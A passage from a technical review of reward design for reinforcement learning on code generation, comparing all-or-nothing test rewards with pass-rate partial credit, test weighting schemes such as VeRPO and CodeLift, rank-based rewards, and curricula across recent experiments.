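This agreement matters only if the model reaches the optimum. A small model may be unable to solve some problems, so it maximizes the pass-rate reward on them by passing as many tests as it can. A larger model's training may end long before it reaches the optimum. Updates also change weights that the model uses for every problem, so a habit that earns partial credit on one problem can displace a better approach to another. In each case, the outcome depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies,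 and A and B show that the two rewards can rank them differently.

A common training option can even move the optimum itself. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from its starting version. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing program y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy writes y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

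Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's programs pass every test, half pass 80% of the tests, and the rest pass none. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the binary reward passes every test about 96% of the time. Under the pass-rate reward, it does so only 1.5% of the time, and nearly all its other programs pass 80% of the tests. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the best policy almost always passes every test under either reward. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty, so this effect can't explain their results.

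*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) derives a related result for a reward that gives credit for passing each successive test-coverage threshold. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is a normalised geometric mean of the policies that would be optimal for each threshold alone, so it is a compromise between passing every test and reaching the lower thresholds. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it multiplies the weight of every program for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the corresponding result step by step for text of finite length.

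## Does rewarding the share of tests passed produce better programs?

In most direct comparisons, it does not. Models trained on the pass rate often improve faster at first, but they finish about level with models trained on the binary reward, or slightly behind them. In a few experiments the pass rate did produce better programs, but each has some feature that makes it hard to compare with the rest.

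### The final scores

Mistral, a French AI company, tried the pass-rate reward while training its first reasoning models, and *Magistral* (2025) lists it among the approaches that failed to improve results. Mistral usually ran each program on 20 randomly chosen tests and rewarded correctness only if the program passed all of them. To compare the two rewards, it trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each. With the pass-rate reward, the trainer discarded only a third as much data, because fewer groups of responses had identical scores, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Its responses also grew longer more slowly, which may be part of the reason, since Mistral found that average reward rose with the logarithm of response length. Mistral guesses that partial credit sends a "false signal" to incorrect solutions, but it didn't test this.

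Comparing the two runs after the same number of steps favors the binary reward. Mistral fills each batch only with groups of programs that did not all receive the same reward, so the binary run had to generate more programs to complete the same 250 steps. The pass-rate run finished sooner, and it is unknown how well it would have done if trained for as long as the binary run.

Li and colleagues gave both rewards the same number of generated programs instead. The training problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and the 403 test problems were newer ones from the same two sources. They used three models:

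- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's output
- Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model

All three models trained with GRPO, and the distilled model also trained with RLOO. Within each pair of runs, only the reward differed. Training was strictly on-policy, meaning every program came from the current version of the model and was used for only one update. Training therefore didn't need the corrections for outdated data that many trainers require. Those corrections could have affected the two rewards differently. Each run lasted 768 steps, or about 14 passes through the training set.

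| Model and algorithm | Pass@1: binary | Pass@1: pass-rate | Pass@16: binary | Pass@16: pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

(Percentages, averaged over the 403 test problems.)

Pass@1 hardly differs in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B scores 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. Pass@16 is lower with the pass-rate reward in every pair, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each gap is only seven to nine problems, so chance could explain any one of them, but all four are in the same direction.

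Li and colleagues drew 16 programs per problem from the distilled model, so pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives the average success rate on those problems. In the GRPO runs, this was about 70% with the binary reward and 74% with the pass-rate reward. The model trained with the pass-rate reward therefore solved slightly fewer problems, but solved them slightly more reliably. Partial credit is supposed to have the opposite effect, by helping the model learn to solve problems that it can't learn to solve with the binary reward.

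The two runs also solved nearly the same problems. On the training set, Li and colleagues counted 2,650 problems that the distilled model solved at least once under either reward and 774 that it never solved under either, so the runs agreed on 97% of problems. The remaining 97 problems split almost evenly between the two runs. Some of this agreement is expected, because both runs started from the same model and trained on the same problems, but there is no pair of identical runs to show how much. The 774 failures are more informative, because partial credit had the most room to help on those problems, yet the model never solved them in 14 passes over the training set with that reward. On the test set the runs agreed on 94% of problems, with 15 solved only by the binary run and 8 only by the pass-rate run.

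Other studies mostly found the same. In an ablation of their method, Wang and colleagues found that the raw pass rate did worse than the binary reward on LiveCodeBench (29.6 against 30.5) and CodeElo (29.4 against 31.6), but slightly better on HumanEval+. *CodeScaler* (2026) instead used pass rates as labels to train a reward model, which then scored programs. The average over four benchmarks was 42.4 with pass-rate labels and 42.9 with binary labels.

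### The early lead, and two attempts to keep it

Under GRPO, the distilled model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, but the binary run caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one. For example, in one group of 16 programs, half might pass 40% of the tests and half 60%, while in another, half pass none and half pass all. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1 and +1, while RLOO gives about ±0.11 to the first and ±0.53 to the second. GRPO therefore gives groups without any full pass far more influence over early training than RLOO does.

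If partial credit helps early in training but misleads later, switching to the binary reward partway through should help. Li and colleagues trained the distilled model on the pass rate for 256 steps and on the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, almost exactly the scores of the run that used the binary reward throughout. The switch avoided the lower pass@16 of the run that used only the pass rate, which suggests that the drop comes from staying with the pass rate rather than from starting with it.

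They also gave harder tests more weight, imitating a scheme from Xiaomi's MiMo model. To rate the tests, they collected solutions from three models and sorted each problem's tests into thirds by how often those solutions passed. Training with this reward gave 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16, no better than rewarding the plain pass rate. Xiaomi did not publish every detail of its scheme, so they tested one approximation of it.

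### Why the extra signal did little

For the distilled model, Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate is close to binary in practice. This would happen if the tests for a problem all checked much the same thing, so that programs passed or failed them together. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, however, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

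They then examined the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and looked for problems where none of the model's 16 programs passed every test, so the binary reward provides no training signal. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to solve these problems and kept the 392 for which it produced a fully passing program, which they used as the reference. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update from the model's own 16 programs and measured whether the model became more likely to generate the reference.

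The likelihood of the reference program hardly changed. As a control, a rewritten version of the reference was added to each group and given a reward of 1. The original reference then became noticeably more likely under both rewards, so the probe can detect a change. This is an easy test, though, because the added program is a paraphrase of the one being measured.

The mathematics of a small step helps to interpret this result. The change in the reference's log-probability is approximately

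Δ ≈ η × (A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + … + A₁₆k₁₆)

Here η is the step size and Aᵢ is the advantage of program i. The term kᵢ, an inner product of two gradients, measures how much making program i more likely also makes the reference more likely. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every program had the same kᵢ, the sum would be zero however much the pass rates differed. The sum is clearly positive only if the programs that pass more tests also have a larger kᵢ.

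The programs in the earlier group pass 9, 5, 5 and 1 of ten tests and have advantages of +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. If the program that passes nine tests uses a dead-end method and has k = 1, while the one that passes a single test uses the right method with a bad bug and has k = 2, the sum is 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, so the update makes the reference less likely. If both had k = 1, the sum would be zero and the update would not change the reference's likelihood. A change near zero over hundreds of problems therefore points to a weak relation between a program's pass rate and how far it pulls the model towards the reference.

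Li and colleagues also ran the probe on one program at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some programs' updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely. The researchers call this gradient conflict and blame it for the weak overall effect. But any group-relative method should produce mixed signs, so they are weaker evidence than the near-zero total. Programs for the same problem share much of their text, so kᵢ is probably positive for most of them. Updates from programs above the group's average then make the reference more likely, and updates from those below it make the reference less likely. The binary reward would do the same in a group with both passes and failures.

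The probe can explain why partial credit brings no benefit, but even the total does not explain the lower pass@16. In groups with no full pass, the binary reward produces no update, so the almost ineffective update from partial credit is no worse. The drop may come from groups that do contain a full pass, where partial credit can shrink the correct program's lead over the others.

The probe's result is also hard to reconcile with the pass-rate run's early lead under GRPO, because groups without a full pass are most common early in training. If the updates from those groups were nearly useless, the lead must have come from something else or from an effect that the probe misses. The probe is narrow, since it uses only one reference solution and one step. Many problems have several correct solutions, and an update towards a different one could register as zero or negative. An update might also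 teach a skill, such as reading input correctly or avoiding slow loops, that helps only on other problems or only after many more steps.

### Pass rate as a measure of closeness

All this rests on the claim that passing more tests does not reliably mean a program is closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues' main example is the matrix problem described earlier, in which a slow program that relied on division passed 84% of the tests and could receive a higher reward than a flawed program closer to the reference solution.

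The example also shows that the ranking depends on what "closer" means. The slow program's arithmetic is correct for nonzero entries, but it runs too slowly. Li and colleagues count it as further away because fixing it means replacing the method, while fixing the other means correcting a mistake. That standard is reasonable for a person editing code, but it may not predict which program is the better starting point for a model's next thousand updates.

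To find out how common such cases are, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every wrong program for the 392 problems with the reference and explain why it was wrong. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, overfitted the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both helpful and harmful programs.

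They report that, by these labels, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one in 36.5% of the 318 mixed groups. In 57.4% of all 392 groups, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

The 36.5% figure is more informative than the 57.4% figure. In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is a poor but not worthless guide. The 57.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because a group counts if it has just one badly placed program of each kind. A group of eight helpful and eight harmful programs would meet this condition more than 99% of the time if their advantages were assigned by coin toss.

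The figures also depend on a language model's judgment, and in the main analysis the judge could see each program's pass rate. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with different prompts and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of mixed groups with the wrong order stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share of groups with opposing advantages was far less stable. It fell from 57.4%, the highest of eight estimates, to 41.9% when DeepSeek-R1 could no longer see the pass rates, to 21.7% when it applied a stricter definition of harmful, and to 23.0% with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt.

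*CodeLift* (2026) makes a similar argument about software repair, without relying on a judge. Developers test some functions much more heavily than others. If an issue asks for four functions, one with 17 tests and three with one test each, a patch that implements only the first passes 85% of the tests, while a patch that implements the other three passes 15%. Many tests also check behavior that already worked, which adds to the imbalance, and most tests pass on nearly every patch. A patch can therefore score highly by passing only easy tests, while progress on the hard ones barely changes the score.

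All of Li and colleagues' runs used group-relative training, and they limit their conclusion to it. Older methods train a critic, a second network that predicts the expected score, and can give different tokens of a program different advantages. This might make better use of partial credit, because the updates from programs for the same problem would no longer have to oppose one another. But a critic learns to predict whatever reward the designer chose, so the slow matrix program would still earn more than the one with a fixable mistake.

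### Experiments in which partial credit won

The most direct counterexample is *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It compared the two rewards on an eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench when trained with the pass rate and 59.2 with an all-or-nothing reward. The paper also points to a higher average reward during training with the pass rate, but the average would be higher even if the two models were identical, because every wrong program that passes a test gets a higher reward under the pass rate.

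The gain of 1.8 points may be the same early lead that Li and colleagues saw. The comparison lasted only 100 steps. At the batch size of the team's main recipe, 100 steps cover 12,800 problems, less than one pass through its 18,000 coding problems. The recipe also divides by the standard deviation within each group, as Li and colleagues did when they saw a large lead.

Mistral's run was also short, at 250 steps, and the binary reward did better. But Mistral normalises advantages across a minibatch instead of within each group, so groups with small differences in pass rate get small advantages, as in RLOO. It also replaces the silent groups, so the binary reward loses fewer updates. These differences could explain why the two results differ, although nobody has varied them one at a time.

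Su and colleagues' recipe also trains the model to imitate the correct answers in each group, which may have helped. This extra term pushes the model towards programs that pass every test, regardless of the reward, so their pass-rate run may not have relied on partial credit alone.

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, on a later release of Qwen3-4B, the model that did worse with the pass rate in Li and colleagues' experiments. They trained the model partly to revise its own earlier programs and compared three rewards. The linear reward is the share of all the tests that a program passes before its first failure, which differs from the ordinary pass rate because it ignores any tests passed after that failure. The squared reward is the square of that share.

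| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Binary | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

(Pass@1 in percent, averaged over 16 runs of the evaluation.)

A program that fails only the third of ten tests has a pass rate of 0.9, but its linear reward is 0.2 and its squared reward is 0.04. The score depends on the order of the tests, and a program can't make up for an early failure by passing many easy tests later. Squaring widens the gap between high scores and a perfect score, so a program that first fails after 80% of the tests gets 0.64 rather than 0.8. Fu and colleagues attribute the squared reward's advantage to the fact that it gives little credit for the early tests and much more for the last ones.

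The binary run stands out because it barely improved on the starting model, possibly because of the training data. In about 44% of the examples, the model had to revise a program it had already got wrong. Full passes are likely to be rare on these examples, so a binary reward often gives every attempt the same score. The result is good evidence that some form of partial credit can help when the binary reward is failing, but weak evidence for the ordinary pass rate, which Fu and colleagues did not test.

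Partial credit can also be made much smaller than the reward for a full pass. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the pass rate for a partial pass. In the earlier example, policy A solves a problem 30% of the time and otherwise passes nothing, while policy B always passes 80% of the tests. B earns more under the plain pass rate, but under this reward A averages 0.26 and B only 0.08. A would earn less than B only if it solved the problem less than 15% of the time, compared with 80% under the plain pass rate.

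This design is meant to cope with faulty tests, since language models wrote much of the test suite. If one test in 200 is wrong, a correct program earns just under 0.1 instead of 1.1. But the other programs for that problem are unlikely to do better, so the correct one still tends to get the highest advantage in its group. In training Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the graded reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84 to 68.39 and the share of Codeforces problems solved from 38.47% to 38.50%. Adding and selecting better tests had a larger effect, raising the LiveCodeBench score from 65.41 to 67.84 with the binary reward.

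## Can better weighting or timing make partial credit work?

The plain pass rate rarely beats the binary reward, so researchers have tried weighting tests differently or using partial credit only at the start of training. Both changes have improved the final programs in some experiments and made no difference in others. The gains were clearest for models that revised their programs over several turns and for one model that at first solved none of its problems.

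### Points for easy and hard tests

Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, borrows subtask scoring from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem many times, measured how often the attempts passed each test, and grouped the tests into difficulty levels. Each level is worth a share of the reward.

Xiaomi tried two ways of awarding these shares. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's share only if it passes every test at that level and all easier levels. Under the soft scheme, a program earns an equal part of a level's share for each test it passes at that level.

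The two schemes can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard test, and each level is worth half the reward. Program X passes the nine easy tests and fails the hard one, so it gets 0.5 under both schemes. Program Y passes the hard test but only six of the easy ones, so it gets 0.83 under the soft scheme and 0 under the strict one. The strict scheme suits an olympiad, where a method that solves the hardest subtask usually solves the easier ones too, but it gives no credit to a program with the right method and a bug that shows up in easy cases.

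Xiaomi supports the two schemes with a single plot comparing them with a baseline, and gives no scores in the text. The finished model scored 57.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 52.3 before reinforcement learning, but that gain reflects the whole training recipe. Li and colleagues found no benefit from their approximation of the soft scheme. *CodeLift* also tried fixed difficulty weights when training a model to repair software, and the model's scores dropped clearly within 50 steps.

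Fixed weights can become outdated because a test that was hard before training may be easy after a few hundred steps. In VeRPO, Wang and colleagues recalculate the weights from each new group of programs.

### How easy tests outweigh hard ones

VeRPO's weights come from an analysis of the baseline in group-relative training. Let wⱼ be the weight of test j, and let sⱼ be 1 if a program passes it and 0 otherwise. The program's reward is the sum of wⱼsⱼ over all tests. Averaging sⱼ over the group gives the share of programs that pass test j, written ρⱼ, so the average reward in the group is

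baseline = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + w_mρ_m

Easy tests have a ρ close to 1. If there are many of them, they make up most of this sum, even when each has a modest weight. A program then scores above the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than other programs do. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

Most training problems have this imbalance. Before training, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time on 53% of the problems in TACO and 58% of those in CodeContests. The imbalance grows during training, as tests of medium difficulty become easy.

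Subtracting the baseline from a program's reward shows more exactly where the bias comes from:

advantage = w₁(s₁ − ρ₁) + w₂(s₂ − ρ₂) + … + w_m(s_m − ρ_m)

A test that every program passes adds zero to every advantage, so any number of such tests would do no harm. Tests that most programs pass but some fail can cause problems. If 90% of programs pass a test (ρ = 0.9), passing it adds only 0.1 of its weight to a program's advantage, while failing it subtracts 0.9. A program that solves a hard case but fails a few easy ones can therefore end up with a negative advantage.

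VeRPO gives each test the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ)

The numerator favors hard tests, and a larger α favors them more strongly. The denominator N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests whose pass rates are close to ρⱼ, so a large cluster of easy tests has to share its influence. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

To see what each part does, suppose programs X and Y belong to a group of ten in which the pass rate is 0.9 on each easy test and 0.1 on the hard test. The smoothed count is then about 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one. The table uses α = 1.

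| Weighting | Program X | Program Y | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Difficulty only, exp(−ρ) | 3.66 | 3.34 | 3.38 |
| Cluster size only, 1/N | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

Under the raw pass rate, X is above the average and Y is below it, so training makes X more likely and Y less likely. Weighting by difficulty narrows the gap but still leaves X above the average and Y below it. Most of the change comes from dividing by the size of the cluster, which lifts Y far above the average and puts X exactly on it. The difficulty weight then moves X slightly below the average.

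Y may use the right method and have a small bug, or it may handle one unusual case and get ordinary ones wrong. The weights favor Y either way, because they are based on the assumption that progress on rarely passed tests is more valuable. This assumption is plausible for a model that already passes most tests, but the formula can't be used to check whether it holds for a particular program.

The corrected weights also create a new problem, because Y gets 90% of the maximum score of 1.31 while failing three of the ten tests. VeRPO therefore adds an outcome term, a separate reward of 1 for a rollout that ends in a full pass, discounted by 5% for each turn. Ignoring the discount, Y then gets about half as much as a full pass.

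### What the corrected weights achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems, with α = 2. With one attempt per problem in training and evaluation, VeRPO's average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward. With up to four turns, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, where the score rose from 31.61 to 40.44.

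They then removed parts of the method or replaced the weights. The table gives multi-turn results on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with binary reward | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Outcome term alone | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Raw pass rate alone | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Raw pass rate and outcome term | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 30.28 | 35.23 |
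| Difficulty weights and outcome term | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| Corrected weights alone | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Corrected weights and outcome term (VeRPO) | 33.07 | 40.44 |

The corrected weights did better than the raw pass rate and the difficulty weights, with or without the outcome term. This supports the argument that the number of easy tests matters as well as their individual weights.

Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's improvement, however. Training with only the outcome term gave a score about 3 points higher than GRPO's on Codeforces, a third of VeRPO's total gain. Like GRPO's reward, that term is all-or-nothing, except that it is discounted for extra turns. The discount may have helped, and so may the fact that VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

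The gain on Codeforces may also be smaller than the nearly nine points reported in the table. In the plot of scores during training, the GRPO run ends at about 34% and VeRPO at about 40%, a gap of six points. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, VeRPO's average gain was 3.53 points. But after VeRPO training, this model scored 36.34 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 33.07 for the larger one. This reversal suggests that scores can shift by a few points for reasons unrelated to the reward.

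*CodeLift*, by a different team, tested rewards for software repair. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with several rewards and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires more complex changes across several files.

| Reward | Verified: pass@1 | Verified: pass@8 | Pro: pass@1 | Pro: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 34.63 | 56.80 | 16.54 | 41.73 |
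| VeRPO's weights | 34.45 | 55.40 | 19.50 | 42.86 |
| CodeLift | 38.30 | 62.80 | 20.16 | 43.23 |

Training collapsed early when the reward was the raw pass rate, and VeRPO's corrected weights prevented this. Compared with the binary reward, those weights did equally well on Verified at pass@1, slightly worse at pass@8, and better on Pro.

CodeLift's own weights also correct for repeated tests. VeRPO makes tests with similar pass rates share their influence, even when they check unrelated things, whereas CodeLift groups tests only if exactly the same patches pass them. CodeLift also treats patches with identical test results as one, so a common mistake doesn't count more because many patches share it. It then weights each group of tests in proportion to the share of distinct patches that fail it.

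Take the issue described earlier, in which one function has 17 tests and three others have one test each. Suppose one patch implements only the heavily tested function, a second implements the other three, and a third implements just one of those three. Their pass rates are 85%, 15% and 5%. CodeLift forms three groups of tests:

- the 17 tests that only the first patch passes, with a weight of 0.4
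- the single test that the second and third patches pass, with a weight of 0.2
- the two tests that only the second patch passes, with a weight of 0.4

The patches now score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so the one with three working functions comes first. The method infers these groups only from the patches it is given, which is why it treats the last two functions as one. The scores in the table come from the full method, which also gives credit for intermediate states of the codebase, so they don't measure the effect of the weights alone.

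### Tasks with no pass or fail

Calibration matters even more when a task has no correct answer to check a program against. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, programs look for good solutions to problems such as planning a short route, and the judge gives each valid solution a numerical score. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12 of these tasks.

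Averaging the raw scores causes two problems. First, test cases with large numbers dominate the average. If one program scores 5,000 and 10 on two cases and another scores 4,900 and 50, the first has the higher average, although it is only 2% better on one case and scores a fifth as much on the other. Second, many copies of a mediocre program can outweigh a single excellent one, much as policy B's programs outweighed policy A's full passes in the earlier example.

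Lin and colleagues' method, RiVER, ranks the programs separately on each test case. In a group of 16, the best program gets a reward of 1, the second gets 0.5, and the reward then falls in equal steps to −0.5 for the weakest valid programs. A program that crashes or breaks the rules gets −1. RiVER uses each program's average reward over ten test cases directly as its advantage.

They compared this with rewards based on raw scores, on winning alone, and on evenly spaced ranks. They also tested whether training on these contests helped on LiveCodeBench and USACO, a set of American olympiad problems, where a program has to pass every test.

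| Reward | Qwen3-8B: contest rating | Qwen3-8B: pass/fail average | GLM-Z1-9B: contest rating | GLM-Z1-9B: pass/fail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | 48.6 | 805 | 42.8 |
| Raw scores | 903 | 48.7 | 886 | 44.7 |
| Winner only | 926 | 48.4 | 915 | 45.0 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5 | 931 | 43.9 |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0 | 962 | 46.2 |

(The pass/fail average covers two releases of LiveCodeBench and USACO.)

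All four rewards raised the contest rating, but only RiVER improved Qwen3-8B's pass/fail average by more than a fraction of a point. GLM-Z1-9B gained about 2 points from raw scores and 3.5 from RiVER. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that gains from raw scores don't transfer to ordinary programming problems is therefore true of Qwen3-8B but too strong for GLM-Z1-9B. Both models did best with a reward that combined a clear margin for the winner with graded feedback for the rest.

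A sharp threshold can also work better than a graded score. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared graded credit across a leaderboard of human solutions with a binary reward for reaching the top 30% of the same leaderboard. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the binary reward was consistently better at producing programs that met stricter standards, such as the top 10%. Like RiVER's margin for the winner, the threshold keeps mediocre programs from earning much of the reward.

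### Partial credit first, full passes later

Changing when partial credit applies can matter more than changing the weights, at least when a model starts with no successes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with problems based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data.

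In the main experiment, the program has to accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as one blue mark followed by three red ones. In one failed attempt, the starting model's program rejected the tape at the first mark that didn't fit, instead of reading on to look for the sequence later. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them in three ways:

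- With the binary reward throughout, the model never improved, because every attempt failed.
- With the pass-rate reward throughout, it improved at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no full passes.
- With the pass-rate reward first and the binary reward afterwards, the share of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

The plateau in the second run makes sense for this kind of problem. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct, so it can earn partial credit without looking for the sequence.

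The long delay in the third run makes sense because the binary reward needs few full passes to work. Each step produced 768 programs. If one in 10,000 was a full pass, the model would find one about every 13 steps, or roughly 35 in 450 steps. Each would have a strong effect because GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage. The pass-rate phase therefore only had to raise the success rate from zero to a tiny positive number, and the binary phase could then raise it further.

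Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period without visible progress. They saw a similar jump without partial credit when they trained the same model to simulate bouncing balls. A binary reward was enough there because the model could already solve some of the problems at the start.

Training on easier problems can also replace the pass-rate phase. The model mastered the same task after practising on simpler puzzles and then on puzzles about matching patterns. When the second set was about comparing binary numbers instead, the model made little progress, although those puzzles were about as hard as the pattern-matching ones. Partial credit is more practical in that it doesn't require finding a suitable set of related problems.

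However, this does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, where the program must insert marks at the front of the tape, the pass rate rose a little during the first phase and then leveled off. The model never produced a full pass, so switching to the binary reward could not help.

### Why some experiments gained and others did not

The gains from timing seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that switching from the pass rate to the binary reward made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the models differed in ability at the start of training. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems, so the binary reward worked from the beginning. Sun and colleagues' model could solve none, so the binary reward had nothing to reinforce until training with partial credit produced the first full passes.

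On the pattern-matching puzzles, where the starting model had a low but nonzero success rate, 100 steps of pass-rate reward made later training faster and steadier. This fits the RefineRL result described earlier, where partial credit helped but the binary reward barely improved the model.

But a starting success rate of zero is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues' distilled model never solved 774 of its training problems under either reward. The difference may be how similar the problems are. All 742 of Sun and colleagues' problems ask for the same kind of program with a different sequence, so a model that solves one learns a method that works on the rest. In a varied collection, solving one problem may help little with the next. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that a large mixed dataset dilutes the signal from its hardest problems.

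**The number of turns** may explain part of VeRPO's success. Its average gain was 3.12 points with up to four attempts but 1.26 with a single attempt, which is not far from Li and colleagues' null results. A rollout ends as soon as a program passes every test, so every turn before the last is a failure. A binary reward scores all these failed turns the same, while a weighted test score can separate the useful ones from the useless ones. Partial credit therefore also improves credit assignment across turns, which it can't do with only one program to score. Fine-grained scores might help in multi-turn training even if they are a fairly poor measure of how close a program is to correct.

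**The outcome term** also matters. On Codeforces, adding it to the raw pass rate raised the score by more than 6 points, to 1.07 points above the outcome term alone. The term widens the reward gap between a nearly correct program and a correct one. Under the plain pass rate, policy A earned more than policy B only if it solved the problem more than 80% of the time. Adding 1 for each full pass lowers that threshold to 40%. Li and colleagues' pass-rate runs had no such term, so their results apply more directly to partial credit that replaces the binary reward than to partial credit that supplements it. The term is not essential, however, because CodeLift beat the binary reward without one.

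**Normalisation** seems to matter less. Dividing by the standard deviation can undo some of VeRPO's weighting, because it enlarges small differences on easy tests. Adding this step to VeRPO lowered its Codeforces score from 40.44 to 38.05, still well above the binary reward's score. Normalisation also can't explain why Li and colleagues found no benefit, since they found none with RLOO either, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

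## Should a program earn credit for compiling, running or resembling a solution?

Credit for compiling, running or resembling a solution can help when a model rarely writes code that runs, or when tests are missing or take too many resources to use. Otherwise, these rewards mostly improve what they measure. For example, if programs earn credit for compiling, more of them compile, but few more are correct.

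When every program in a group fails every test, the pass-rate reward is 0 for all of them, even if one is missing a bracket and another does nothing. One argument for rewarding programs that compile, run or resemble a reference solution is that such rewards can still give these programs different scores.

### Four outcomes and a reference solution

*CodeRL* (2022) scored each program by how far it got:

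- −1.0 if it did not compile
- −0.6 if it compiled but crashed
- −0.3 if it ran but failed at least one test
- +1.0 if it passed every test

Passing some of the tests earns nothing extra, and the largest step by far is the one from a wrong answer to a full pass. Once every program in a group runs, only −0.3 and +1.0 remain, and GRPO would give the same advantages as with the binary reward. The partial credit therefore disappears by itself as the model improves. After training, the model's programs had fewer compile errors but more runtime errors, as one would expect if some of them had moved up just one step. (CodeRL also trained a second network to turn these outcomes into feedback on tokens, and RLTF, a system from 2023, penalised the lines that caused an error.)

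*CodeRL* rejected similarity to a reference solution as a reward. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added it. Their system, PPOCoder, keeps CodeRL's four values and adds two scores:

R = outcome + syntax-tree match + data-flow match

A syntax tree represents a program's nested structure, such as a condition inside a loop. The syntax-tree match is the share of the reference solution's subtrees that also appear in the generated program. A data-flow graph records which variables get their values from which others, and the data-flow match is the share of the reference's links that also appear in the generated program's graph. PPOCoder also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward.

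Each of the two match scores can add up to 1 point, so together they can outweigh the 1.3-point difference between failing a test and passing them all. Suppose a near copy of the reference has one wrong comparison and fails a test. With match scores of 0.9 and 1.0, its reward is −0.3 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.6. A correct program that uses a different method might get only 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. Unlike the pass-rate reward, this reward can rank a wrong program above a correct one.

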